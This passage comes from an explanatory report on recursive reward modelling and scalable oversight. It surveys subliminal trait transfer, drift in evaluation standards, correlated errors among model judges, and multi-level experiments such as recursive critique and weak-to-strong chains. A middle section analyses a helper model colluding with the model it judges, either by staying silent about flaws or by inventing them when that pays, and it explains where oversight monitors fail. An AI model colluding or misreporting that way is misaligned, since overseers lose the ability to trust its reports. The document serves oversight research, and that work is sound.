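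Self-rewarding goes further by having the model, rather than a person, grade the answers it will train on. Wolf and colleagues mention an earlier scheme that repeatedly trained reward models on synthetic preferences and improved their performance on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. Improvement on a fixed benchmark is good evidence against drift on the kinds of questions it contains, but it isn't evidence about how a model's assistance affects people's judgements.

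### Traits that pass from one model to another

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up another model's preferences from data that seem unrelated to them, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output containing anything but numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. The student sometimes starts to name the cat as its favourite animal.

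Nief and colleagues considered the effect fragile. It depended on the student getting similar instructions in training and testing. In one comparison, a student named the wolf 50% of the time with the same system prompt as in training, but only 13% of the time with no prompt. The effect disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights. It appeared only with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on to the model, and was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size, or rank.

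Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute the claim that LoRA is responsible. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate for every rank. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each rank, the smallest LoRA add-ons transferred the trait most strongly. After training on 25,800 number sequences, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trainable. With 500,000 sequences, the fully trainable student also acquired the preference strongly. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) also reports transfer without LoRA, using a teacher whose internal activations the researchers had altered. The effect therefore depends heavily on the training set-up but doesn't require LoRA.

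People would struggle to find such a trait by inspecting the data. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) replaced a teacher's sequences with synthetic ones to test whether the distribution of its numbers could carry the trait on its own. In small models, the synthetic sequences preserved 40–92% of the transfer. This suggests that much of the signal lies in how often each number appears across the dataset, so every individual example could look normal.

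Ordinary text can also carry a trait from one model to another. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that a teacher model with a preference for dolphins paraphrased sentences critical of them, and a student model trained on the paraphrases still became more favourable to dolphins. Across the experiments, training on paraphrases raised preferences by up to 19 percentage points. A helper's summary could therefore be faithful and still pass a trait to a model trained on it. In basic recursive reward modelling, though, A(k) is trained only on a reward fitted to people's verdicts, not on its helper's text.

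One of the experiments by Feng and colleagues comes closer to this, because the student learned from comparisons between answers that already existed. The researchers told a model that it loved owls and used it to score each comparison in existing datasets:

w = [log π(r⁺|p, s) − log π(r⁻|p, s)] − [log π(r⁺|p) − log π(r⁻|p)]

Here r⁺ and r⁻ are the preferred and rejected answers to prompt p, and s is the instruction to love owls. The score w is high when s makes the model favour r⁺ over r⁻ more strongly. The researchers kept the highest-scoring comparisons and trained a student on them. In many cases the student came to favour owls, even though the teacher wrote none of the answers.

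This experiment differs from assisted rating in important ways. The researchers selected comparisons for their bias, in one dataset keeping only the top 5% of those with a positive score, and the student was the same model as the scorer. A helper that occasionally swayed a rater towards one answer would have a much weaker influence. But the experiment shows that the choice of comparisons alone can transmit a bias.

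It also suggests that two safeguards can conflict. The student's training included a penalty for moving away from its starting model, like the one Wolf and colleagues used. On one dataset, the student barely acquired the bias when the penalty's strength was 0.02, and raising the strength from 0.04 to 0.16 increased the transfer. Developers use such penalties to limit over-optimisation, so a setting that protects against one source of drift may strengthen another.

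Testing only for the expected trait may not be enough. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers one of 30 traits, such as a favourite colour, and measured how much the probability of each possible answer rose in the student. In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer rose more than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher that liked emerald could raise "green" more than "emerald". The teacher's trait still came first about one time in four, compared with one in 30 by chance, but an auditor looking only for emerald would often underestimate the change.

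Nearly all these experiments follow a trait through a single step. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed one through ten generations, with each student becoming the next one's teacher. The researchers estimated the trait's strength from the models' internal activations. It dropped sharply in the first generation, then levelled off, and in generations eight to ten it was 0.587, 0.583 and 0.575 of the original teacher's. The fitted curve falls by only about 7% each time the number of generations doubles.

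Extrapolating this curve back suggests that the first student kept about 73% of the trait. Anyone who had measured only that step and assumed the same proportional loss every time would have predicted about 4% after ten generations, but the actual figure was 57.5%. A first measurement can make drift look more temporary than it is. The evidence is narrow because it comes from three selected chains with one harmless trait in one model, and the researchers restarted every student from the same base. They also can't tell whether the trait would eventually disappear or settle at some level.

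Evidence that models pass on favourite animals does not by itself show that they pass on standards of judgement. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that studies using teachers that like something can't show whether the student acquires the liking or just a tendency to mention it. A helper that mentions owls too often is much less of a problem than one that approves of bad arguments. Researchers would need to test directly whether leniency or indifference to a type of flaw passes between models in the same way.

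### What could hold the standard in place

Training the agents at all levels jointly, as Leike and colleagues suggest, should help with the fourth entry point, where a helper has to judge unfamiliar outputs. It should help less with the other three, because every agent could adapt to the same shifted standard at once. Traits may also pass between the agents more easily if they are copies of one model. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found much weaker transfer between different models than within the same one. Wolf and colleagues' results also suggest caution about continually updating a single model, since the models they carried forward recovered poorly from early over-optimisation.

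Another remedy is to collect fresh human judgements at every level and keep the old ones. This worked well for Wolf and colleagues, and in recursive reward modelling it would work best if some of the judgements came from people working without AI help. Suppose the average score shifts by 2 points in the same direction at each level, and unaided judgements undo a fifth of the accumulated drift each time. The drift then levels off at 10 points instead of growing without limit, so a partial correction is enough as long as it is made at every level.

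However, unaided people can provide this correction only for outputs they understand. A developer can check that the latest helper's standard still matches unaided people's on short plot summaries, but its standard for corporate networks could drift while the scores on those summaries stayed the same. Old judgements are limited in a different way because they also preserve people's original mistakes.

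Checks against real outcomes don't depend on anyone's current standard, so they may be the best protection available for a computer program or a short-term forecast. For a transit system they would come too late, because many more levels could have built on the same standard by then. Outcomes also can't settle every disagreement. Once the line is running, the city can find out how many people use it and what it cost, and correct a model that forecast either one badly. But if the model has drifted towards giving cost too much weight, the city can't tell from those figures, because people still have to decide how much cost should matter.

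## Collusion and shared blind spots between helper and judged model

A helper is most useful when its mistakes are independent of those of the model it helps to judge. But the same developer often trains both models, and they sometimes share weights, so the judged model may produce exactly the flaws that the helper fails to report.

Suppose a model writes a program with a security hole, and the helper's review doesn't mention it. There are three possible reasons:

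- Deliberate coordination: the helper noticed the hole and kept quiet as part of a plan to mislead the rater.
- Collusion that training rewards: the helper scored better in training when it left out flaws like this one, so it came to leave them out more often. Neither model needs a plan, or any information about the other.
- A shared blind spot: neither model recognises the hole as a flaw, because both learned from similar data.

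Rewarding the helper for the flaws it finds should reduce collusion that training reinforces, but it can't make a helper report a flaw it doesn't recognise. Researchers could partly distinguish blind spots from collusion by putting the same flaw in a program by an unrelated author. If the helper misses it there too, it probably has a blind spot. If it reports the flaw there but not in the related model's program, it is treating the related model more leniently, though this could come from a preference for familiar style rather than a plan. Deliberate coordination is the hardest to establish, because it depends on why the helper didn't report the flaw. Benchmark studies of shared errors provide almost no evidence about it, since the models in them had nothing to gain by coordinating.

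### When silence pays

An example shows how training can reward a helper for staying silent about flaws. The judged model gets 10 points if the rater approves its program and 0 otherwise. The helper gets 2 points if the rater accepts a flaw it reports, loses 1 if the rater dismisses the report as a false alarm, and gets 0 if it reports nothing. The penalty seems sensible because it discourages false alarms.

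Now suppose the program has a real flaw that is hard to explain. The rater would accept a report of it only 25% of the time, and would reject the program in those cases. Reporting the flaw earns the helper 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.25 points on average. Both models do better if the helper doesn't report it.

Developers can change this by thoroughly investigating a random 10% of programs and giving the helper 8 extra points whenever they confirm a flaw it reported. Reporting is then worth −0.25 + 0.1 × 8 = 0.55 points on average.

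| | Helper's average score | Judged model's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Helper stays silent | 0 | 10 |
| Helper reports the flaw | −0.25 | 7.5 |
| Helper reports the flaw, with the bonus | 0.55 | 7.5 |

Without the bonus, the helper gains on average from reporting a flaw whenever the rater accepts the report more than a third of the time, whether or not the flaw is real. The helper therefore also gains by inventing plausible flaws. The bonus helps because it depends on whether the flaw is real rather than on convincing the rater.

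Training both models on their combined score would make silence much more attractive. Silence would earn 10 points and reporting 7.25, so the bonus would have to exceed 27.5 points instead of 2.5 to make reporting worthwhile. One network can still play both roles without this problem, as long as what it writes as a helper is trained only on the helper's score.

### Why one-level experiments give collusion little room

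The early critique experiments gave the model almost no incentive to withhold criticism. Saunders and colleagues trained it only to imitate human demonstrations, so it could not raise a score by leaving out flaws. They also required it to critique every answer, even a perfect one.

CriticGPT did learn from rewards, but the contractors who judged its critiques mostly knew what the bug was, and they separately recorded whether each critique caught the planted bug. In terms of the example, their chance of accepting a correct report was close to 100%. McAleese and colleagues also used only requests for critiques in this stage of training, so ChatGPT was not also learning which bugs its critic missed. CriticGPT's bug reports under these conditions are good evidence for rewarding helpers on known flaws, but weak evidence about what a helper would do when the rater can't tell whether its reports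 are true.

That situation arises at the next level, where A(1) helps the raters who judge A(2)'s critiques. Suppose that raters working alone would accept a report of a certain flaw half the time, which makes reporting it worth 0.5 points. If A(1) misses the flaw and tells them the program looks fine, their acceptance rate might fall to 25%, and A(2) would then lose points by reporting it. A(2) would learn not to report a flaw it can detect. A blind spot in one helper can therefore produce collusion in the next without anyone planning it.

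### The case for using related models

The 2018 proposal for recursive reward modelling allows all the agents to be copies of one model, and the first experiments also used closely related models. McAleese and colleagues started every version of CriticGPT and ChatGPT in their study from the same checkpoint (a saved set of weights). They did the same for the reward models, and trained CriticGPT's reward model on a mixture of data for both systems. Saunders and colleagues used a single model as both the helper and the judged model.

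Saunders and colleagues had a good reason to use one model as both author and critic. Neither role is then more capable than the other, so they expected the critic to know about any mistake that the author knows about. A weaker or unrelated critic might miss a mistake that the author could see. They also found that larger models were generally better at criticising their own answers, even though those answers were harder to criticise. If the main danger is a model that knowingly gives a bad answer, a helper with the same knowledge is probably best.

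Shared knowledge is a disadvantage when the judged model can't detect its own mistake, because the helper won't detect it either. Developers therefore have to choose between a helper with the same knowledge as the judged model and one with different knowledge. How much they lose by choosing a related helper depends on how often related models fail on the same cases and how much better unrelated helpers perform.

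### How often models make the same mistakes

Even models from different companies share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and about 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on their errors more often. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture.

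Developers may not always be able to tell which models are related. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

Two models can agree on a wrong answer because it is tempting, even if they have little in common. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this by using other models' answers to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. Pairs among their 38 models still failed together more often than this baseline predicted. But the baseline doesn't fully account for differences in question difficulty, which would also make models fail together.

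Recent frontier models seem to share more of their errors than weaker ones do. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to pick the better of two responses and compared their choices with reference labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, each matched the labels 91–93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always err together. They made joint errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

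Wrong labels could explain part of this correlation. When a label is wrong, every judge that gives the right answer is marked wrong. If 4% of the labels were wrong and three judges with a measured accuracy of 92% otherwise made independent errors, their measured errors would still have a correlation of about 0.43. Hossain and colleagues found that adding label errors made little difference for a group of ten open-weight judges, but those judges were right only 63% of the time, so wrong labels would account for a much smaller share of their apparent errors.

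Shared errors can also make a judge too generous. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models mark the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation reflects accuracy, because the models most similar to a good judge tend to be good themselves. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations for individual judges were between 0.35 and 0.65. In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right, but only 67% of a more accurate Llama model's answers.

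A shared blind spot would have this effect, because a judge that makes the same mistake will mark the wrong answer as correct. But judges may also favour an answer from a related model for its style. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four open-weight families compare one another's answers, with no model judging its own. An answer got 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge in its own family than from other judges, and the gain ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points across the families. Judges could predict text from their own family more easily, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. This suggests that much of the preference comes from familiarity, although Awuni and colleagues don't claim to have shown causation.

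Not every study finds such favouritism. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared model judges with human raters on answers from three models and found no significant preference for a judge's own family. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark that uses frontier models as judges, also found no strong sign that they were lenient towards their own families. Favouritism therefore seems to vary with the judges and the task, while the evidence that models share errors is more consistent.

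In nearly all of these studies, models replaced human raters instead of helping them. A person might catch some of the errors that the helper and the judged model share, but the helper would not flag them.

### The floor on voting

Voting cannot reduce the error rate below the rate of errors that all the helpers share. Suppose a helper is wrong on 5% of outputs, and half of these errors are common to all its copies. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) describes this kind of situation with a "shared failure" that occurs with probability q. Each voter is wrong with probability r when the shared failure occurs and with probability p otherwise, and the voters' errors are independent within each case. In this example, q is 2.5%, r is 100%, and p is about 2.6%, which gives each voter a total error rate of 5%.

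| Number of votes | Majority wrong, all errors independent | Majority wrong, half the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| 9 | 0.003% | 2.5% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 2.5% |

Adding more votes never brings the error rate below 2.5%. With nine votes, the error rate is about 750 times what it would be if the errors were independent. Nearly all the remaining errors are unanimous, so there is no disagreement among the votes to reveal them.

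Correlated errors don't always set a floor below which more votes can't reduce the error rate. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, with unlimited votes, the majority's error rate is exactly the share of cases in which shared circumstances push each voter's chance of being right below one half. Suppose half of the questions are difficult, and each copy of a model has a 10% chance of being wrong on each difficult question and is never wrong on easy ones. The average error rate is 5%, and errors are correlated because they all fall on the difficult questions. But on every question, each copy is more likely to be right than wrong, so enough votes would remove all the errors.

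Researchers often summarise correlated votes by an effective number of voters. For n voters with an average correlation ρ between their errors, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The effective number of voters in a correlated group is the number of independent voters whose average would vary as much as the group's. It can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the average correlation between voters, so a thousand voters with a correlation of 0.1 are worth about ten independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Their average correlation was 0.39, which makes them worth 2.2 independent voters. The majority was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% if their errors had been independent. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, compared with an expected count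 of less than one if their errors had been independent.

Agreement between copies of one model can be even more misleading. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed sets of 50 answers, each set from one model answering the same difficult science question. For GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, at least 80% of the answers agreed in 77% of the sets. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those sets. Newer models presumably do better on these questions, but a developer who relied on agreement would still be misled wherever the model was confidently wrong.

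Sometimes one helper has the right answer and the others outvote it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. A rater who saw all the answers could do far better than the vote, but only if they could tell a correct minority from a mistaken one. Recursive oversight is meant to get this kind of judgement from people.

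The 2.5% is the share of current outputs on which all the helpers fail. Training could increase this share, because A(k) may learn to produce more such outputs if they are approved more easily than honest ones.

### Correlated errors in AI-written research

The same problem would affect a plan to have AI systems do alignment research and use the results to decide whether the next model is safe. Suppose ten studies all find that a new model is safe, and suppose a safe model would pass every study while an unsafe one would pass each study half the time. If the studies are independent, someone who began with a 50% chance that the model is unsafe should lower this to about 0.1%.

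But suppose all ten studies rely on the same assumption about how the model works, and there is a 10% chance that the assumption is false. If it is false, even an unsafe model passes all ten. Given this risk, a model that passes all ten has about a 9% chance of being unsafe, roughly ninety times higher, even if no study contains any other mistake.

Human researchers also share assumptions, and reviewers share biases. AI researchers' studies would be connected in further ways if the AIs had the same weights, training data and rewards. They could also write more studies than people have time to compare. Some connections would be easy to spot, such as two studies using the same technique. Others might show up only across a whole group of studies and not in any pair.

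Shared blind spots are a problem for recursive oversight because its methods mostly divide a judgement into parts and assume that someone can put the answers back together. A rater could check each of ten studies correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion by treating them as independent. A helper that combines the studies would have to recognise assumptions it may share with the AI systems that wrote them.

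### Rewarding the helper for finding flaws

An adversarial reward is given to the helper for finding real flaws in the judged model's outputs, so the two models' objectives conflict. CriticGPT provides the most direct evidence that this can work. McAleese and colleagues roughly estimated that a larger ChatGPT model without CriticGPT's special training would need 30 times as much pre-training compute to match its bug detection.

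This is evidence that rewards can make a helper better at finding known kinds of flaws, but not that they prevent collusion over many levels. If the reward depends on persuading an assisted rater rather than on finding a planted bug, the helper may again get more reward by staying silent about a flaw that is hard to explain, or by inventing one.

### Using different model families

A helper from another family avoids the favouritism that Awuni and colleagues measured, but its errors may not be very independent of the judged model's. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as strongly correlated between frontier models from different companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between a frontier model and an open-weight one was only 0.07. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier judges raised the effective number of voters from 1.9 to 3.8.

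However, the open-weight judges were much less accurate. The mixed group's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. Recursive reward modelling already uses a helper that is somewhat weaker than the judged model, which should reduce their shared errors a little. But the capability gap between neighbouring levels would probably be much smaller than the gap between these frontier and open-weight models. A larger gap would also leave the helper less able to understand what it was judging.

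Choosing models that behave differently may work better than choosing models from different companies. Tieman and Markou used a text compressor to measure how much structure models' answers to open-ended prompts shared, then compared the models' errors on separate benchmarks. Correlated failure was 48% lower among the most different pairs than among the most similar ones, though still above their chance baseline.

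Differences between the two models may also help with training. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, and the stronger models gained more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes before training. Those labels came directly from the weaker model, but a helper in recursive reward modelling influences labels through a person, so the benefit might be smaller.

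### Human spot checks

Human judgements can reveal errors that all the models share. Using the same measure he applied to his nine models, Kohli estimated that human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent voters, depending on the dataset. This comparison favours people, because the correct answer was whatever most of 100 annotators had chosen. A model would therefore be marked wrong for avoiding a mistake that most annotators made.

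Better ways of combining model votes are a poor substitute for such checks. The established methods that Kohli tested closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap between the panel and independent voters, even with access to the correct answers. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure shared errors and choose a voting method. When they tried this on eight new datasets, with 100 human-labelled examples for each, the procedure selected ordinary majority voting every time. The examples may therefore be more useful for judging how far to trust the vote than for improving it.

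Developers also have to decide which outputs people should check. Jain and colleagues had people check the sentences on which the helper was least confident, which is sensible when low confidence is a good sign of error. But a shared blind spot can make every helper confident in a wrong answer, so people also need to check a random sample of the outputs that all the helpers approved. In Kohli's study, about 9% of the unanimous verdicts were wrong.

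If 2.5% of approved outputs have a flaw that every helper misses, a random sample of 100 has a 92% chance of including at least one flawed output. If the flaw occurs in one output per thousand, developers would need to check about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one. These figures assume that the person checking recognises the flaw. At higher levels that person may need a helper too, and the correlation of 0.42 between frontier models from different companies suggests that using a competitor's model as the helper would only partly solve the problem.

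## Experiments that go beyond one level

Researchers have to build a chain that continues past k = 2 to measure how errors, drift or collusion behave at later levels. Several experiments go deeper than a single assisted judgement, but most add layers of decomposition or turns of critique rather than rounds of training. Two early OpenAI projects came closest to the recursion that the 2018 papers proposed. One used a computer program in place of the human, and the other used human raters.

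### Amplification on toy problems

In their 2018 experiments, Christiano and colleagues ran the whole amplification loop, so the model X learned from answers that earlier versions of X had helped to produce. One of the five tasks was to find the shortest path through a network of 64 points.

In another task, the question is where an item ends up after k applications of a permutation, a rule that sends each of 64 items to one of the others or to itself. The program that stood in for the human can look up the result of a single application, always correctly. For larger k, it splits the question in half. To find where an item ends up after 40 applications, it asks X where the item is after 20, then where an item starting from there would be after 20 more. Each doubling of k adds a layer of subquestions, so questions with k up to 63 have at most five layers.

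At the first layer, where k is 2 or 3, the program does not need answers from X, and Amplify(X) quickly became almost perfect. At each further layer, Amplify(X) was slightly less accurate than X was one layer down, because it needed several correct answers from X. X was always a little less accurate than Amplify(X), which it was learning to imitate.

Errors could accumulate across layers in this setup. Suppose X is right 99% of the time at the first layer, and every later answer needs two correct answers from the layer below. Accuracy then falls to 98%, 96%, 92% and 85% over the next four layers. The error roughly doubles at each layer, an error transmission of about 2. But if X is right 99.99% of the time at the first layer, it is still right 99.8% of the time at the fifth. The experiment was presumably closer to this second case, because the program made no mistakes of its own and X kept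 training on the lower layers while it learned the higher ones.

X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained directly on the correct answers. Training X took about twice as much computation per question, but Christiano and colleagues consulted the program only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task, whereas direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers. The loop moved on to larger problems whenever X matched at least 85% of the answers in its own training data, so this step didn't require the correct answers.

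The program had another advantage over a human rater. In the shortest-path task, it asks X for the next point on the route, then checks on the map that this point is next to the current one. If it isn't, the program answers "?" instead of passing a bad answer to the next layer. A planner who gets a cost estimate for a transit line has no similar way to check it.

The experiment is good evidence that errors don't have to accumulate with repetition, even when each answer depends on several others. It is much weaker evidence about people, who make new errors at every level, such as the 14% in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues. Christiano and colleagues say that their results don't show whether people can break up interesting real-world tasks.

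### Summaries of summaries

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) used raters instead of a program and whole novels instead of toy problems. The researchers split each book into an average of about 200 passages. A version of GPT-3 summarised each passage, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the book, which usually took three layers above the passages. Raters wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's summaries, and the researchers trained a reward model on the comparisons.

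The method saved a lot of human effort, since reading a full book took a rater more than 12 hours on average, over 50 times as long as one of the smaller summarising tasks. Wu and colleagues say that their method can count as a form of recursive reward modelling if the lower-level summaries are seen as help for the rater.

The full version of the training, which used one model for every layer, also went past k = 2. People judged the model's passage summaries by reading the passages. They then used those summaries to judge the next layer, and the model trained on those judgements wrote the summaries that people used to judge the layer above that.

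However, raters judged each summary only against the text the model had received, which above the first layer was a set of summaries, not the book. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand, meaning for a dance. The model saw only that passage and reported a marriage proposal. A rater one layer up who followed the instructions would have had to approve a summary that repeated the mistake and mark down one that correctly mentioned a dance.

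The judgements therefore rewarded the model for faithfully passing on errors. In recursive reward modelling, the rater is supposed to judge the real task with the helper's assistance, and so could have gone back to the chapter when something looked odd. Wu and colleagues thought this design would have been better and might have let fewer errors accumulate. They didn't use it because their models could read only a limited amount of text at once, and it would have complicated their software and made the raters' work harder.

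To evaluate the finished summaries, Wu and colleagues had two people read each of 40 popular books published in 2020, which the model could not have seen in training. The readers gave more than 5% of the best model's summaries 6 out of 7, and more than 15% of them 5 out of 7. On average, though, the model's summaries were significantly worse than those written by people. The finished summaries also scored significantly lower than the model's summaries at any single layer, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors accumulating from layer to layer.

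This is direct evidence of accumulation, but it doesn't measure error transmission. Some of the drop may have come from the change of judges, since people who had read the book could notice mistakes that people who had read only the summaries below could not. A separate finding points more clearly to transmission through the raters. They agreed less about which higher summary was better when they found the lower summaries less coherent.

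The extra levels of training also brought no benefit. One version of the model was trained only on the first 10 to 13 passages of each book and the single summary that combined them, so it stopped at k = 2. It did about as well as the version trained on all the layers. The last of the large models trained on all the layers was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues had no good explanation for this. They had not tuned the large models much, and they couldn't rule out a bug or chance.

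The model trained to k = 2 handled the higher layers without further training, which supports the view that success at one level can carry over when every level involves the same kind of task. But further training at the higher layers, where recursive oversight is supposed to prove useful, produced no measurable improvement.

### Critiques of critiques

A different way to go deeper is to have people judge critiques instead of answers. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether criticising a critique is easier than criticising an answer, and whether this continues at higher orders. The procedure works as follows:

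1. Two people answer the same multiple-choice question and show their reasoning.
2. A critic reads both answers, explains what is right or wrong with them, and gives an answer of their own.
3. A second-order critic reads two such critiques along with the original answers, and also gives an answer.
4. A third-order critic does the same with two second-order critiques.

A third-order critique uses seven pieces of work, so the fair comparison is with a majority vote among seven independent answers. The researchers recruited 32 graduates and gave them 64 questions per task. Two of the tasks included third-order critiques.

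| Accuracy | English reading | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 49.1% | 66.3% |
| Vote among seven answers | 57.0% | 85.9% |
| Critique | 58.1% | 82.5% |
| Second-order critique | 60.9% | 90.6% |
| Third-order critique | 67.2% | 93.8% |

Third-order critics did better than the vote on both tasks, so their success didn't come only from pooling more people's work. In mathematics, though, the vote alone accounts for about 20 of the 27 points between a single answer and a third-order critique. The difference between second and third order was four questions out of 64 in English and two in mathematics, which could easily be chance.

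In the setting closer to oversight, Qwen models wrote the answers and critiques, and people judged only the last step. The questions were harder, and the models did better on them than the people did alone.

| People's accuracy | Alone | Judging answers | Judging critiques | Judging second-order critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B model | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, 72B model | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
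| English, 7B model | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, 72B model | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |
| Average | 39.1% | 62.1% | 64.5% | 64.1% |

The first step raised accuracy by 23 points on average, and the next two together added only two points. In three of the four settings, people did worse with second-order critiques than with first-order ones. Measuring only the first step would have given no reason to expect this. With 64 questions, the differences between the later steps are too small to show that deeper critique does harm, but they give little support to the claim that critique keeps getting easier at deeper levels.

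Wen and colleagues also compared people's accuracy with that of the AI outputs they were judging, which shows how much the people added. On average, people were about 5 points more accurate than the answers, 5 points more than the critiques, and 2 points more than the second-order critiques.

They also removed every question that the model always got right or always got wrong, because its outputs on those questions were all alike and they would have learned little about criticism from them. But all of a model's critiques are likely to share a blind spot on questions it always gets wrong, so the experiment left out the cases in which deeper critique would be most likely to fail.

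When models did all the judging, critics rarely gave the right answer if both of their inputs were wrong. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model did so only 1–2% of the time at every order. When one input was right and the other wrong, it chose correctly 52–56% of the time, little better than picking at random. Gemma 2, a small Google model, got 14% right at the first order when both inputs were wrong, but only 3% at the third. Newer models would presumably be better critics, but these results are what one would expect if higher-order critics mostly follow whatever the lower ones agree on.

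Here depth means turns of critique. The models were fixed, and nobody trained a helper on the judgements that people made.

### Chains of models that train one another

In weak-to-strong training, a stronger model trains on labels from a weaker one. No human rater is involved, so the method can't show whether assistance improves people's judgement. But researchers can run several steps in sequence, and each model's mistakes can then pass to the next through training.

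*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) reports an early chain of this kind on chess puzzles. The smallest model supervised a larger one, which supervised a still larger one, which supervised the largest. The researchers measured how much of the gap the student closed between its supervisor's performance and the performance it would reach if trained on correct solutions. For example, if the supervisor solves 50% of the puzzles and the student would solve 80% after training on correct solutions, a student that solves 65% has recovered half the gap. The chain recovered more of the gap than training the largest model directly on the smallest model's labels, and the benefit was greatest for large students.

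Intermediate steps can help, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose students always recover half the gap between their supervisor's performance and what they could achieve with correct labels. If the supervisor is at 50% and the final student could reach 80% with correct labels, training it directly gives 65%, as before. Now add an intermediate model that could reach 65% with correct labels. It reaches 57.5%, and the final student, supervised by it, reaches 68.75%. But if the final student recovers only a third of its gap, perhaps because the intermediate model's mistakes are more consistent and so easier to imitate, it reaches 65%, the same as without the intermediate model. The benefit of the chain therefore depends on how well the later steps work, which can't be determined from the first step alone.

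*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* concludes that simple chains can help in some settings but won't be enough to align models much smarter than their supervisors. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) reports a later, less encouraging test, in which a weak model trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then trained GPT-4o mini. The aim was to pass on a concept, such as a style of answering, without the weak model's lower accuracy. The intermediate step gave GPT-4o mini's accuracy some protection, but generally not enough.

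Some later methods use the word "iterative" for something other than adding levels of oversight. *EnsemW2S* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2025) trains several weak models in turn, each concentrating on the words that the previous ones got wrong. The weak models then jointly label data for one stronger student, whose accuracy improved by up to 3.2%. But all the weak models learn from the same correct labels, so none inherits another's mistakes, and the method has only one step of weak supervision however many weak models it uses.

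Before training begins, *Trust Functions* (2026) estimates which of the weak teacher's labels to trust, instead of using a chain. It notes that methods that change the training procedure, including chains, often require several teachers, repeated queries or complicated pipelines. If such estimates worked at every level of a recursion, fewer of the helper's mistakes would reach the next model.

### Agents that delegate to copies of themselves

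The most recent experiments with deep recursion come from work on agents. A recursive agent can split a task and hand the parts to new copies of itself, which can do the same. In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) train agents to do this by reinforcement learning and report that the agents can handle much harder tasks than those they were trained on. According to Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, most other work still trains agents to delegate only one level deep, so an agent can assign subtasks but its assistants can't. Their own agents delegate to a depth of three.

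This is depth in the sense of decomposition, but it raises the same problem as recursive oversight. The developers can check whether the whole task succeeded, but the agent invents its own subtasks, and these come without an answer key. Gandhi and colleagues have a program or a judge model label each subtask as a success or a failure. Lyu and colleagues instead have the agent itself write a short list of weighted criteria before it delegates the subtask. A separate call to the same model then scores the result as

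s = g × (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …)

Here g is 1 if the assistant completed the subtask and 0 otherwise, each c is a score between 0 and 1 on one criterion, and the weights w add up to 1. Suppose an agent asks an assistant to make a ladder, and gives a weight of 0.7 to ending up with a ladder and 0.3 to leaving the other agents' planks alone. An assistant that makes the ladder out of those planks scores 0.7, and one that never finishes scores 0.

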